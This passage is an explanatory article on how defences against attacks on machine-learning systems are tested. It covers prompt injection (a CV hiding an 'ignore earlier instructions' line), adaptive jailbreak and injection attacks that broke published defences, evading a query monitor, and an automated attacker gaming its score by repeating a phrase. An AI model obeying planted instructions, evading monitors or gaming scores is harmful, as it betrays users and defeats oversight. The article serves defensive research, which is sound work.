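# Measuring defences in AI security: why testing is needed and how trade-off curves compare defences

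## Attacks, defences and the two numbers that describe a defence

Machine-learning systems learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, and this opens them to attacks that have no close counterpart in ordinary software. An attacker may succeed by putting a few stickers on a road sign or planting a paragraph on a web page, without stealing a password or breaking into a server. Researchers call the study of such attacks adversarial machine learning. A defence is any change to a model, its training or the system around it that is meant to make attacks fail.

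Defences usually make a system less useful in some way. A filter strict enough to stop most attacks tends to block some honest users as well, and a model trained to resist tampered images may become less accurate on untampered ones. Judging a defence therefore takes two measurements: how often attacks still succeed, and how well the defended system performs its normal task.

### Three attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In the best-known case, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign in a pattern meant to pass for graffiti. An image classifier, which is a model that sorts pictures into fixed categories, then labelled it a 45 mph speed limit sign, though a human driver would have seen a vandalised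 stop sign. The researchers had used a computer search to find marks that pushed the classifier towards that wrong answer from many distances and angles. They kept the marks on the sign because an attacker cannot repaint the background. The stickers fooled the classifier in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. However, the researchers had built the classifier and could inspect all of it, which most attackers could not do with a real car.

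Membership inference is an attack on privacy in which the attacker guesses whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Suppose a hospital trains a drug-dosing model on patients with a certain disease. Anyone who finds out that a neighbour's record was in the training data learns that the neighbour has the disease. The attack is possible because models often respond differently to records they were trained on, typically with more confidence. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) built imitation models whose training records they knew. They used the outputs of these models to train another model to distinguish members from non-members, then applied it to the real target, which they could only query. On a Texas hospital discharge dataset, their guesses were right more than 70% of the time. Random guessing would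 be right 50% of the time if half the records were members, so this is a real leak, though guesses about any one patient remain far from certain.

Prompt injection is an attack on language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots and AI assistants. The attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, to divert it from the user's task. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) gives the example of a recruiter who asks a language model to score job applications. One candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The candidate needs no access to the recruiter's system, because the model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one stretch of text and predicts what should come next, with no built-in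 boundary between instructions and information. Programmers learned to fix a similar weakness in databases by keeping commands and data apart, but David C doubts that language models will ever get an equally complete fix.

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares prompt injection to phishing, because a third party misleads the model without the user's knowledge. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from a jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker and wants the model to do something its developer forbids. In prompt injection the user is usually the victim, and the damage grows with what the assistant has permission to do, such as sending email or deleting files.

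### What a threat model specifies

Nobody can judge a lock without some idea of who will try to open it. In security, this idea is called a threat model, which is a set of stated assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows, can access and can spend.

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), sorts attackers' goals into disrupting a service, forcing wrong outputs and extracting private information. For generative systems, it adds getting round the owner's restrictions on use. Attackers' knowledge ranges from "white-box", where they know everything about the model, to "black-box", where they know little or nothing about its insides. Access is separate from knowledge. The job candidate can only change one document that the recruiter's model will read, while someone attempting membership inference can only send the model questions. For attackers who can only send questions, it also matters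 whether they see the model's numerical confidence in each possible answer or just its final answer.

The attacker's budget covers computing time, the number of attempts and, for images, usually the size of the alteration. An altered image x′ usually counts as an adversarial example if the classifier gets it wrong and D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where x is the original image, D measures the distance between the two images and ε is the largest change allowed. One common version lets the attacker shift every pixel by at most 8 on a brightness scale that runs to 255, which is hard to see. The limit is somewhat artificial, since someone who puts stickers on a real object doesn't have to stay within it, but it ensures that research groups who adopt it are measuring the same thing.

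Without a threat model, a claim about a defence has no definite meaning. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that such a claim is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. Suppose a manufacturer advertises a sign reader as "robust to tampering", and it fails on a stop sign that someone has painted entirely black. If that counts as tampering, the claim is false, and would be false of any sign reader. If the manufacturer can reply that it didn't mean this sort of tampering, it can say the same of every later attack, and no experiment can refute the claim.

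Carlini and colleagues hold that anyone who tries to break a defence must stay within the threat model its designers stated. An attack outside that threat model may well show that the defence is of little practical use, but it does not contradict the designers' claims.

Under Kerckhoffs' principle, a long-standing rule of cryptography, defenders should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. They may keep a small secret, such as a key, if they can easily replace it and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. A defence that relies on a secret design will fail once an attacker learns that design, so serious evaluations use adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

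An attack's success rate can depend heavily on where it is tested. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published road-sign attacks on four commercial car models without inside knowledge of the cars' software. They focused on attacks that try to make a sign go undetected. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 had no effect, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average of 51.6% on unfamiliar academic models. The new results don't show that the cars are safe, because an attack worked every time against certain functions of certain cars. But the published average would have greatly overstated how well the attacks worked on most of the cars.

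### Attack success rate and utility

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked cases, in which the attacker reaches the stated goal. Utility measures how well the system does its legitimate work, such as the share of pictures it labels correctly or tasks it completes. Suppose an email assistant completes 90 out of 100 ordinary tasks. Testers then plant a hostile instruction in the emails for another 100 tasks, and the assistant follows it in 40 of them. Its utility is 90% and its attack success rate is 40%.

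High accuracy on ordinary inputs is very little evidence that a system can resist attack. The classifier that misread the stickered stop sign was 91% accurate on its normal test images. Random testing finds failures only by chance, whereas an attacker searches for them and may need only one. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding even one failure.

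Neither number is enough alone, because a bad design can score best on either one. If the email assistant refused every request, its attack success rate and its utility would both drop to zero. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, call this result "safe-but-useless" and point out that any language-model defence can achieve it trivially. If the developer added no defence at all, the assistant would keep its full 90% utility but still obey planted instructions 40% of the time.

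An assistant could also refuse half of all requests at random. This would halve attack success to 20%, and its maker could truthfully advertise that. But it would also halve utility, to 45%, because random refusal blocks honest requests as often as hostile ones. A useful defence must distinguish between the two better than chance.

*Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) describes the ideal defence as one with an attack success rate of zero and no loss of utility. Real defences usually fall well short of this. *PISmith* (2026) tested seven defences against prompt injection and found that they tended to be either useful but easily broken, or harder to break but much less useful.

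Both definitions leave room for choices that can change the result considerably, such as what counts as a successful attack. In Agent Security Bench, a set of tests for AI agents (assistants that carry out tasks by using software tools), any use of the attacker's tool counts as a success. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) argues that several of those tools do nothing harmful, so a defence is scored lower even when it is right to allow them. For attacks on road signs, testers must choose whether to score single camera images or the whole drive. Wang and colleagues found that commercial systems generally remember a detected sign until the car has passed it, so an attack that hides the sign in most images fails if the system detects it even once. When they accounted for this memory, some attacks with reported success rates of roughly 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even when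 the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

The number of attempts matters too. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the developer Anthropic reported in 2026 that prompt injection against its Claude Opus 5 model succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. These figures come from different tests, and neither is the single attack success rate of Opus 5. Even a 1% success rate "still represents meaningful risk", Anthropic said when writing about the earlier Opus 4.5. At that rate, an assistant that encounters a thousand planted instructions will follow about ten.

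A system's utility can be high when there is no attack and low under attack. An assistant that stops work whenever it meets a planted instruction never obeys one, so its attack success rate is zero by the usual count, but anyone who can plant text can stop it from working. *Indirect Prompt Injections* therefore measures utility both with no attack present and with hostile text in the material.

### Proof and testing

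A few defences come with a mathematical proof. Differential privacy, for example, guarantees a limit on how much any one training record can change a program's output, which caps how well any membership inference attack can do. The cap doesn't cover other threats, such as someone copying the model, and developers often choose settings that leave it rather high.

Most defences have no such proof, and the only evidence for them is that the attacks people tried failed. NIST warns that new attack techniques may defeat many of these defences. A measured attack success rate is therefore only a lower bound on what a better attacker could achieve, and it can be far below the true figure. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 language-model defences, most of which had been published with attack success rates near zero.

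To judge a defence, an evaluator fixes the threat model, runs the strongest attacks it permits and records how often they succeed. The evaluator also runs the defended system on its ordinary tasks and records how much worse it performs than without the defence. Plotting these two numbers against each other for each setting of the defence lets the evaluator compare it with other defences and with no defence.

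## Why an untested defence cannot be relied on

An attack success rate depends on the attack as much as on the defence. If the attack is weak, the rate is low even when the defence does nothing. Defences that looked almost perfect in their designers' tests keep failing, often against fairly simple methods, because the attacker acts after the defender.

### The attacker chooses last

A defender has to commit to a defence before the attacker, who can see it, picks an attack. Once a company has released an email assistant, for example, anyone can study it, try attacks on it and change tactics when those fail. The company usually can't respond until the next update.

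A static attack, such as a published list of hostile instructions, is fixed in advance without reference to the defence under test. Suppose the maker of the email assistant adds a filter that blocks any message containing one particular phrase. If all 100 test emails use that phrase, attack success drops from 40% to zero. An attacker who finds out about the filter can reword the phrase in about a minute, and the rate goes back to roughly 40%. This second attack is adaptive, meaning that the attacker uses knowledge of the defence and keeps adjusting the attack until something gets through.

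Real defences fail in less obvious ways, but many have the same weakness because their designers built them around known attacks. Nasr and colleagues point out that this is more dangerous in security than elsewhere in machine learning. A translation model that has learned its training examples too closely will still translate similar sentences well, but an attacker looks for cases unlike the training examples.

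A little notation makes the consequence exact. Write s(d, a) for the success rate of attack a against defence d, and let A be the set of all attacks that the threat model allows. An attacker can use whichever works best, so the number that matters is

S(d) = max s(d, a), taken over every a in A.

No evaluator can try every attack in A, so the evaluator tries a smaller set T and reports the highest success rate found there. Since every attack in T is also in A, the reported rate is only a lower bound on S(d), and the evaluator cannot tell from that rate alone how close it is to S(d). A reported rate of 1% could come from an excellent defence or from a useless one tested by an attacker who made little effort.

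A successful attack therefore proves that the defence can be broken, but when an attack fails, others may still succeed. The bound holds only if the successes are real and the sample is large enough to rule out luck. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, an automated attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase until the model echoed it, which revealed almost nothing about the defence. The researchers checked their successful attacks by hand to catch such cases.

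### Assuming that the attacker knows the design

Kerckhoffs' principle is that a defender should assume the attacker knows the design. Auguste Kerckhoffs set it out in 1883 in *La cryptographie militaire*, an essay on military ciphers. So many people know how an army's cipher works that the army can't rely on all of them to keep it secret.

Modern cryptographers also assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power, and Nasr and colleagues do the same for machine learning. They accept a defence as secure if breaking it would take more computation than current technology can supply, as with a good cipher, but not if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can beat it in 24 hours.

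Keeping a defence's design secret can help a little without making the defence reliable. MELON, a defence against prompt injection, runs the assistant twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the material. If the assistant takes the same action both times, such as sending an email, the instruction probably came from the material, so MELON raises an alarm. The attacker is not supposed to know about the second run. Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON on the model Llama-3.3 70B without using knowledge of the defence, and succeeded 76% of the time. When they gave the attacker full knowledge of the design, the attacker learned to plant instructions that applied only outside a summarising task, and the success rate rose to 95%.

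Critics object that very few organisations face such a capable attacker. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that most companies should not pay for a robust model, meaning one that resists adversarial examples. They calculate when such a model would break even. Let A now stand for the ordinary model's accuracy, p for the share of inputs that are attacks, and z for the accuracy lost by making the model robust. If every attack beats the ordinary model, the robust model is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs, and all mistakes cost the same, then the two models are equally good when z = pA. For a model that is 95% accurate and receives 1% attacks, the break-even loss is 0.95 percentage points. The robust model would therefore need to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having, even before counting the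 extra cost of training it.

The result depends heavily on the assumed costs. Raff and colleagues say that a successful attack can cost orders of magnitude more than an ordinary mistake, for instance when a fraudster moves a loan out of reach of the courts. If it costs only ten times as much, the acceptable loss under their equation rises from 0.95 points to about 8.7. The value of p is also hard to know in advance, and it will probably rise once criminals discover that an attack works.

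Raff and colleagues consider attacks that require complete knowledge of a model impractical against the average company, because anyone with that much access usually has an easier option. For example, a person who could secretly alter a hospital scan to change a diagnosis could alter the patient's record instead. But Raff and colleagues think attacks that force wrong outputs with little or partial knowledge of the model are realistic. They also describe an antivirus product whose customers could take the software apart at home and work out how to get malicious files past it. They think a robust model is one of the few workable remedies in that case.

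In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) similarly complain that researchers let hypothetical attackers send a model one suspicious query after another, when a real service would notice. To show this, they built a monitor that remembers the last 50 queries and raises an alarm if a new one looks too similar. On a robust image classifier, it caught 93 out of 100 attacks by someone who knew everything about the model but did not try to avoid the monitor.

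They then let the attacker hide the suspicious queries among ordinary pictures. With 35 rounds of ordinary pictures between attack rounds, the attacker succeeded 25 times instead of 7, and Eykholt and colleagues report almost complete success with longer gaps. The monitor is still useful, because the attacker has to make extra queries and guess how far back the monitor checks. But the 93% figure was measured against an attacker who didn't adapt, so it would have been a poor guide to how well the monitor stops one who does.

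Much of this disagreement is about which threat model to choose. If attackers can send only 20 queries a day, the threat model should include that limit, and the evaluator should look for the best attack within it. The evaluator doesn't have to assume that the attacker has a copy of the model. A company may also reasonably decide that it is unlikely to interest experts and so doesn't need protection against them. But that is a judgement about who will attack, and it doesn't make the failure of a weak attack any more informative about the defence.

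Such judgements can also go out of date. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered pictures so that AI assistants would misidentify what they showed. They used a method from 2016 and worked only on freely available image models. They had no inside access to the assistants they attacked, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In tests of passing off one person as another or getting explicit images past content filters, they succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time across six models. Zhang and colleagues concede that critics had reasonably dismissed adversarial examples as a curiosity. The attack became useful once people started asking assistants whether a news photo was real or which watch to buy.

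### Ten defences, then thirteen

The longest record of broken defences comes from research on image classifiers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, which are images doctored to fool a classifier. A detector is an extra component that tries to recognise and reject these images, so the classifier doesn't have to get them right. Carlini and Wagner bypassed all ten by searching for images that fooled the classifier and the detector together, rather than the classifier alone.

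The following year Athalye and colleagues showed that many other defences had only hidden the information that standard attacks use to search, a problem known as gradient masking. After that, researchers broadly accepted that they should test a defence with adaptive attacks, and many tried. In 2020, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they examined, even though the designers had attempted such tests. This result is in some ways more worrying than the earlier work, because these designers knew they should use adaptive attacks, but the ones they used were too weak.

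### Twelve language-model defences

By 2025, researchers working on language models had largely gone back to weaker tests. They commonly reused a fixed set of known hostile prompts, or ran an automated attack from earlier work without adapting it to the defence. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations published *The Attacker Moves Second* to show what these tests missed.

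The 12 chosen defences work in four different ways. Three add wording to the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted material. Three train the model on examples of attacks, and four use a separate filter to spot hostile text. The remaining two, including MELON, rely on a check the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

Every attack ran in a loop that proposed a hostile text, scored the result, kept the best attempts and revised them. Nasr and colleagues used four versions of this loop, and for each defence they picked the versions they thought most likely to work.

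- Gradient-based attacks use the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes of wording would help most. The researchers used this on only one defence, because they consider it unreliable for text.
- In reinforcement learning, one language model attacks another. It gets five attempts in each session, sees the results, and is then trained towards whatever worked best.
- In a search attack, a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts, with a limit of 800 queries to the target.
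- For human red-teaming, where people play the attacker, they ran an online contest with 40 challenges, over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, though the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, was 96%, compared with a reported 2%. Against Circuit Breakers, a training method meant to stop jailbreaks, it was 100%.

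AgentDojo provides the clearest comparison. It is a set of tests in which an assistant does office and travel tasks using material that contains hostile instructions. The table shows how often a static attack and the search attack succeeded with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant.

| Defence | How it works | Static attack | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% |
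| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | 21% | 95% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | Hidden second run | 0% | 89% |

The static attack never succeeded against another model, GPT-5 Mini, with any of these defences or without one. But the search attack succeeded against the undefended model 75% of the time. Testing a new defence on GPT-5 Mini with the static attack could therefore have produced a perfect score for a defence that did nothing.

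The successful attacks usually worked around what the defence was designed to do. Prompt Sandwiching reminds the assistant of the user's task, so the attacker presented the hostile action as a step needed to complete that task. Filters look for text that seems malicious, so the attacker wrote text that resembled an ordinary office rule. A filter could catch such text only by also blocking many honest messages.

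People did better than the search attack. In each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one contestant succeeded, while the search attack succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison isn't quite fair, because up to several hundred people were competing with a single run of a program, but the best individual who attempted all 29 still succeeded in 75%. Most submissions failed, and with Prompt Sandwiching on GPT-5 Mini only 0.2% to 0.3% worked. An average over all submissions would therefore make the defence look very strong, even though somebody broke it.

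Nasr and colleagues warn that their results should not be used to rank the defences. They followed each original paper's test where they could, so the tasks and the definition of success differ between defences. Even within the AgentDojo table, small differences mean little, because the search ran only once per scenario and its results vary a lot between runs. The Protect AI figure also leaves out some tasks that the filter made impossible to score fairly.

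The study also favoured the attacker in one respect. When the search attack faced a filter, it had access to the filter's confidence score, which a company could easily hide. However, where the attack succeeded against a defended Gemini 2.5 Pro, it needed a median of only 14 to 46 queries, depending on the defence.

The researchers did not test defences in which the system decides on all its actions before reading any outside material. They left these out because planted text cannot change a plan that already exists, so the attack would have failed in most of their scenarios. Such systems can do only a limited range of tasks. The study shows that a near-zero result from a static test is very weak evidence that a defence works, but it doesn't show that every defence fails.

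### A failed attack that could have ended the inquiry

A case from 2026 shows how easily an evaluator could stop testing too soon. JBShield defends against jailbreaks by examining a language model's internal activity. It scores how harmful a request seems and how much the request resembles a known type of jailbreak, and it flags the request only if both scores are above their thresholds. Its designers reported that attacks succeeded 0% of the time on Llama-3-8B, a small open model. They had even tested an attack modified to target the two scores, but they did not describe it in detail or release its code.

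In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) built three attacks using full knowledge of the model and the defence. Each attack adds text to the end of a harmful request and adjusts that text step by step.

The first attack was designed only to weaken the model's tendency to refuse. It succeeded at most 6.1% of the time, because JBShield still detected nearly all the altered requests. The second was designed only to lower JBShield's scores. JBShield flags a request only when both scores are high, so the attacker had to lower just one. This attack reached 50% when it targeted mainly the harmfulness score, but many of the requests that got past JBShield did not produce a harmful answer. The third attack combined the first two and reached 53.4%. When Derya and Sunar recalibrated JBShield with different numbers of examples, the third attack's success rate ranged from 43.6% to 64.1%.

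If testing had stopped after the first attack, the result would have been 6.1%, from an adaptive attack run by people who knew the defence fully but had not designed it. Most readers would have taken that as roughly confirming the original claim.

The rates cover only the requests for which the attack produced a finished text. In the 53.4% case, that was 88 out of 100, so the attack succeeded on about 47 of the original 100. A version of JBShield that steers the model's answer instead of just flagging the request brought the rate down to 30.7%. All the tests used the same small model.

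Derya and Sunar also propose a replacement defence, and report that their best adaptive attack on it succeeds only 7% of the time while taking 13 times as many steps. This figure is also a lower bound, and the true rate could well be a good deal higher. The new defence detected only 58% of 50 prompts from PAIR, an existing attack that writes natural-sounding jailbreaks. Some of the prompts it missed may not have produced harmful answers, so PAIR's success rate may be below 42%.

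### Does strict testing discourage defence research?

Strict testing makes the work of defence designers harder. They have to show that a defence holds up against every attack in its threat model, while an attacker needs only one success to publish. Eykholt and colleagues say that reviewers often suspect designers of insufficient testing even without evidence of a flaw, and that this discourages researchers from improving defences.

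In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Youqian Zhang (2026) tried to measure the imbalance between attack and defence research. The 16 review papers in Zhang's sample cited 644 different papers on attacks and 518 on defences. Zhang argues that attacks often get credit for working under favourable conditions, while a defence has to work across many models and attackers without making the system much less useful.

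The count depends a lot on which reviews are in the sample. One review of black-box attacks cited 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, while a review of mathematically certified defences cited 162 defence papers and 19 attack papers. The count also doesn't show that strict testing caused the gap. Zhang mentions other likely causes, including that attacks often take fewer resources to carry out and that companies keep many of their defences private.

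Zhang doesn't want fewer attack papers and leaves the remedy open. Weaker testing would be a bad remedy, because people would wrongly trust more defences. The double standard follows largely from logic, because one example is enough to show that a defence can fail, but no number of examples can show that it always works.

Designers would do better to make narrower claims. Nasr and colleagues think that the filters they broke are still useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers, and a filter's maker could claim only that. They also advise designers to spend some time trying to break their own defence by hand, since designers are often best placed to find its weaknesses. They further advise making it easy for others to try.

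### What a proof can and cannot replace

A mathematical proof can put an upper limit on the true success rate, S(d), which testing cannot do. The limit covers every attack within the proof's assumptions, including those that nobody has thought of yet. If a proof shows that attacks can succeed at most 20% of the time, and the best known attack succeeds 12% of the time, then S(d) is between 12% and 20%.

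A proof that a defence works holds only under its assumptions. A typical guarantee for an image classifier is that it gives the same answer for every altered image x′ whose distance from the original image x, D(x, x′), is at most ε. If ε allows only a tiny change to each pixel, the guarantee does not cover stickers on a stop sign, which change some pixels a lot.

The paper introducing MELON has "provable defense" in its title, but Nasr and colleagues still beat MELON in most of their tests. MELON runs the assistant once with the user's request and once with a request to summarise instead, and it raises an alarm if a planted instruction causes the same action in both runs. An instruction that tells the assistant to behave differently when summarising can therefore avoid the alarm, even if the proof holds in other cases.

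A proof also applies to the method as described on paper, not to the working program that an attacker faces. A programmer may put a step in the wrong place or use a faulty source of random numbers, and the program will appear to run normally without providing the promised protection. Auditors have found errors of this kind in privacy software by attacking it. If an attack succeeds more often than the proof allows, either the code is wrong or one of the assumptions doesn't hold, and the proof alone would not have revealed either problem.

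## How to measure how often attacks succeed

A measured attack success rate is only a lower bound, so the evaluator tries to push it as high as the threat model allows. The evaluator fixes what the attacker may do, chooses the attack's goal, searches for inputs that achieve it and scores the results. The evaluator then increases the effort until the success rate stops rising, and estimates how much of the final rate could be due to chance. These steps are easiest to see with image classifiers, because the attacker's limits and the definition of success are both simple.

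### Turning an attack into a search

Suppose that, under the threat model, the attacker has full knowledge of a classifier and can change each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels, a common limit. The attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer. There are far too many possible altered images to try, so the evaluator needs a way to tell whether one failed attempt came closer to succeeding than another.

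The usual guide is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. The most common version, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. If p is 0.9 the loss is about 0.1, and if p falls to 0.1 the loss rises to 2.3. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attack as a maximisation problem:

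max L(θ, x + δ, y), taken over every δ in S.

Here x is the original image, y its correct label and θ the classifier's internal settings, which the attacker can't change. The alteration is δ, and S is the set of alterations the threat model allows. An exact solution would give the worst image the attacker could make, but Carlini and colleagues point out that it is usually intractable to compute, so evaluators approximate it.

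The standard approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The gradient tells the attacker, for each pixel, whether making it slightly brighter would raise or lower the loss. PGD moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, then repeats:

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L(θ, x_t, y)) ).

In this rule x_t is the image after t steps, ∇L is the gradient with respect to the pixels, and α is the step size. The symbol Π is the projection, which brings back any pixel that has gone past the limit. Take a pixel that starts at 100 and a step size of 3. If a brighter pixel keeps raising the loss, it goes to 103, then 106, then 109. The limit is 108, so the projection sets it to 108. (The method climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative, hence the name.)

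A PGD run can get stuck at an image that no small change makes more damaging, even though a more damaging image exists elsewhere within the limit. Evaluators therefore restart PGD from random points. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

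Researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under attack. Subtracting this from 100% doesn't give the attack success rate, because the classifier also gets some unaltered images wrong. If a classifier is 87.1% accurate on ordinary images and 44.0% accurate under attack, the attack lowers accuracy by 43.1 percentage points. Dividing 43.1 by 87.1 gives a success rate of about 49%.

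Language models are harder to search for attacks than image models. Words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixels can, so gradients are a much poorer guide. Rando and colleagues note that people still find stronger attacks on language models than automated methods do. For image models, automated methods found the stronger attacks.

### Gradient masking

PGD works only if the gradient leads it towards adversarial examples. Gradient masking makes PGD fail by spoiling the gradient, without removing any adversarial examples.

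Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Each defence's paper claimed, without proof, that it was robust against an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues bypassed six of those completely and one partly, while staying within each paper's threat model.

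One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. A brightness of 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in brightness either does nothing or flips a digit, so PGD has no gradient to follow. Athalye and colleagues ran the real encoding to get the classifier's answer but used a smooth approximation to compute the gradient, which was slightly wrong but good enough for the attack to work.

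The same trick works on defences that clean up a picture before classifying it. The cleaned picture looks almost the same as the original, so the attacker can compute the gradient as if the cleaning did nothing. If a defence adds randomness, a gradient computed for one random draw may be useless for the next, so the attacker averages the gradient over several draws. Ten draws were enough for one such defence.

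The table gives four of the seven for which the designers' own figures allow a comparison.

| Defence | What it does | Designers' accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, plus training on adversarial examples | Turns brightness into ones and zeros | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | Rebuilds the picture, for instance from clean patches | Over 60% | 0% |
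| Randomisation | Resizes and pads the picture at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Shifts the picture towards a more typical one | 46% | 9% |

The randomisation defence's designers had considered an attack covering many more of the random patterns, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". An attacker only needed to average over a sample of the patterns.

Both defences that did not rely on masking used adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples until it gets them right. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce accuracy below what either paper claimed. Mądry and colleagues' version kept 47% accuracy, while thermometer encoding with adversarial training fell to 30% at the same limit. Adding the encoding had apparently made the classifier easier to attack, although the designers' test showed a large improvement.

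### Checks for a failing attack

Some experiments have a result that the evaluator knows in advance. If the result comes out differently, something is wrong with the attack. Athalye and colleagues list five such checks:

- With no limit on the alteration, the attack should succeed 100% of the time, since the attacker could replace a photo of a cat with a photo of a dog.
- A larger limit should give a higher success rate. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), a survey, repeats this advice and adds that an attack whose success falls as the limit grows is probably flawed.
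- Many small steps should work at least as well as one big step. If they don't, the search is probably getting stuck.
- An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it, who can always be imitated by ignoring the extra information.
- Random guessing should not find adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none, even with 100,000 guesses per image.

An attack with full access to a model should succeed at least as often as one with limited access, but the designers of thermometer encoding reported the opposite. Their full-access attack left the classifier 80% accurate, while adversarial examples made for a different model reduced its accuracy to 67%. A careful reader could have seen from these results that the full-access attack was broken.

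These checks take little effort, and every evaluation should include them. But they can only show that an attack is bad, and Athalye and colleagues say the checks may not catch every case of masking.

### AutoAttack

PGD also needs tuning, and tuning it badly can make a defence look stronger than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that even researchers who tried to follow the published guidelines could evaluate defences poorly. They particularly blamed ordinary PGD's fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss.

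Attacks that use cross-entropy can fail when a classifier's scores are large. A classifier computes a raw score for each label and picks the label with the highest score. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 doesn't change its answers, but it brings the probability of the chosen label so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient the attack relies on to zero. One model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos in ten categories, had this problem without deliberate rescaling. Its accuracy was 81.3% on ordinary images and 79.7% under an improved PGD that still used cross-entropy, but other attacks reduced it to 40.2%.

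Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with a ratio:

−(z_y − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

The numerator is the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves the ratio unchanged, so a defence can no longer hide the gradient by scaling up its scores. The step size is also now set automatically. It starts at twice the allowed change and halves when progress stalls, and the search then resumes from the best image so far.

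AutoAttack is a suite of four attacks that need no tuning by the user. Two are versions of the improved PGD, one with each loss. FAB looks for the smallest alteration that changes the classifier's answer. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses only the classifier's scores, so masking the gradient doesn't affect it. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any attack succeeds on it.

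Counting this way matters because different attacks break different images. One CIFAR-10 defence had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, but its accuracy was 40.0%, 32.3%, 79.3% and 20.4% under the four attacks separately, and 18.5% under all four together. The 79.3%, under FAB, equalled the classifier's accuracy without any attack, so an evaluator who used only FAB would have found no weakness in the defence. Square Attack uses no gradients, yet it lowered accuracy further, to 20.4%, than any of the three attacks that do, which is a typical symptom of gradient masking.

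Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 published models that involve no randomness. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the model's original paper reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. For the remaining model, the two figures differed by 0.03 points. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model fell by only 3 points, from 47.0% to 44.0%, so their conjecture about PGD held up fairly well for their own defence, though it held up badly for some others.

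AutoAttack soon became the usual test for image classifiers, although Croce and Hein had recommended it only as a minimum. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, allows for this by listing the best known accuracy for each defence next to the AutoAttack result, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

### A defence that AutoAttack overrates

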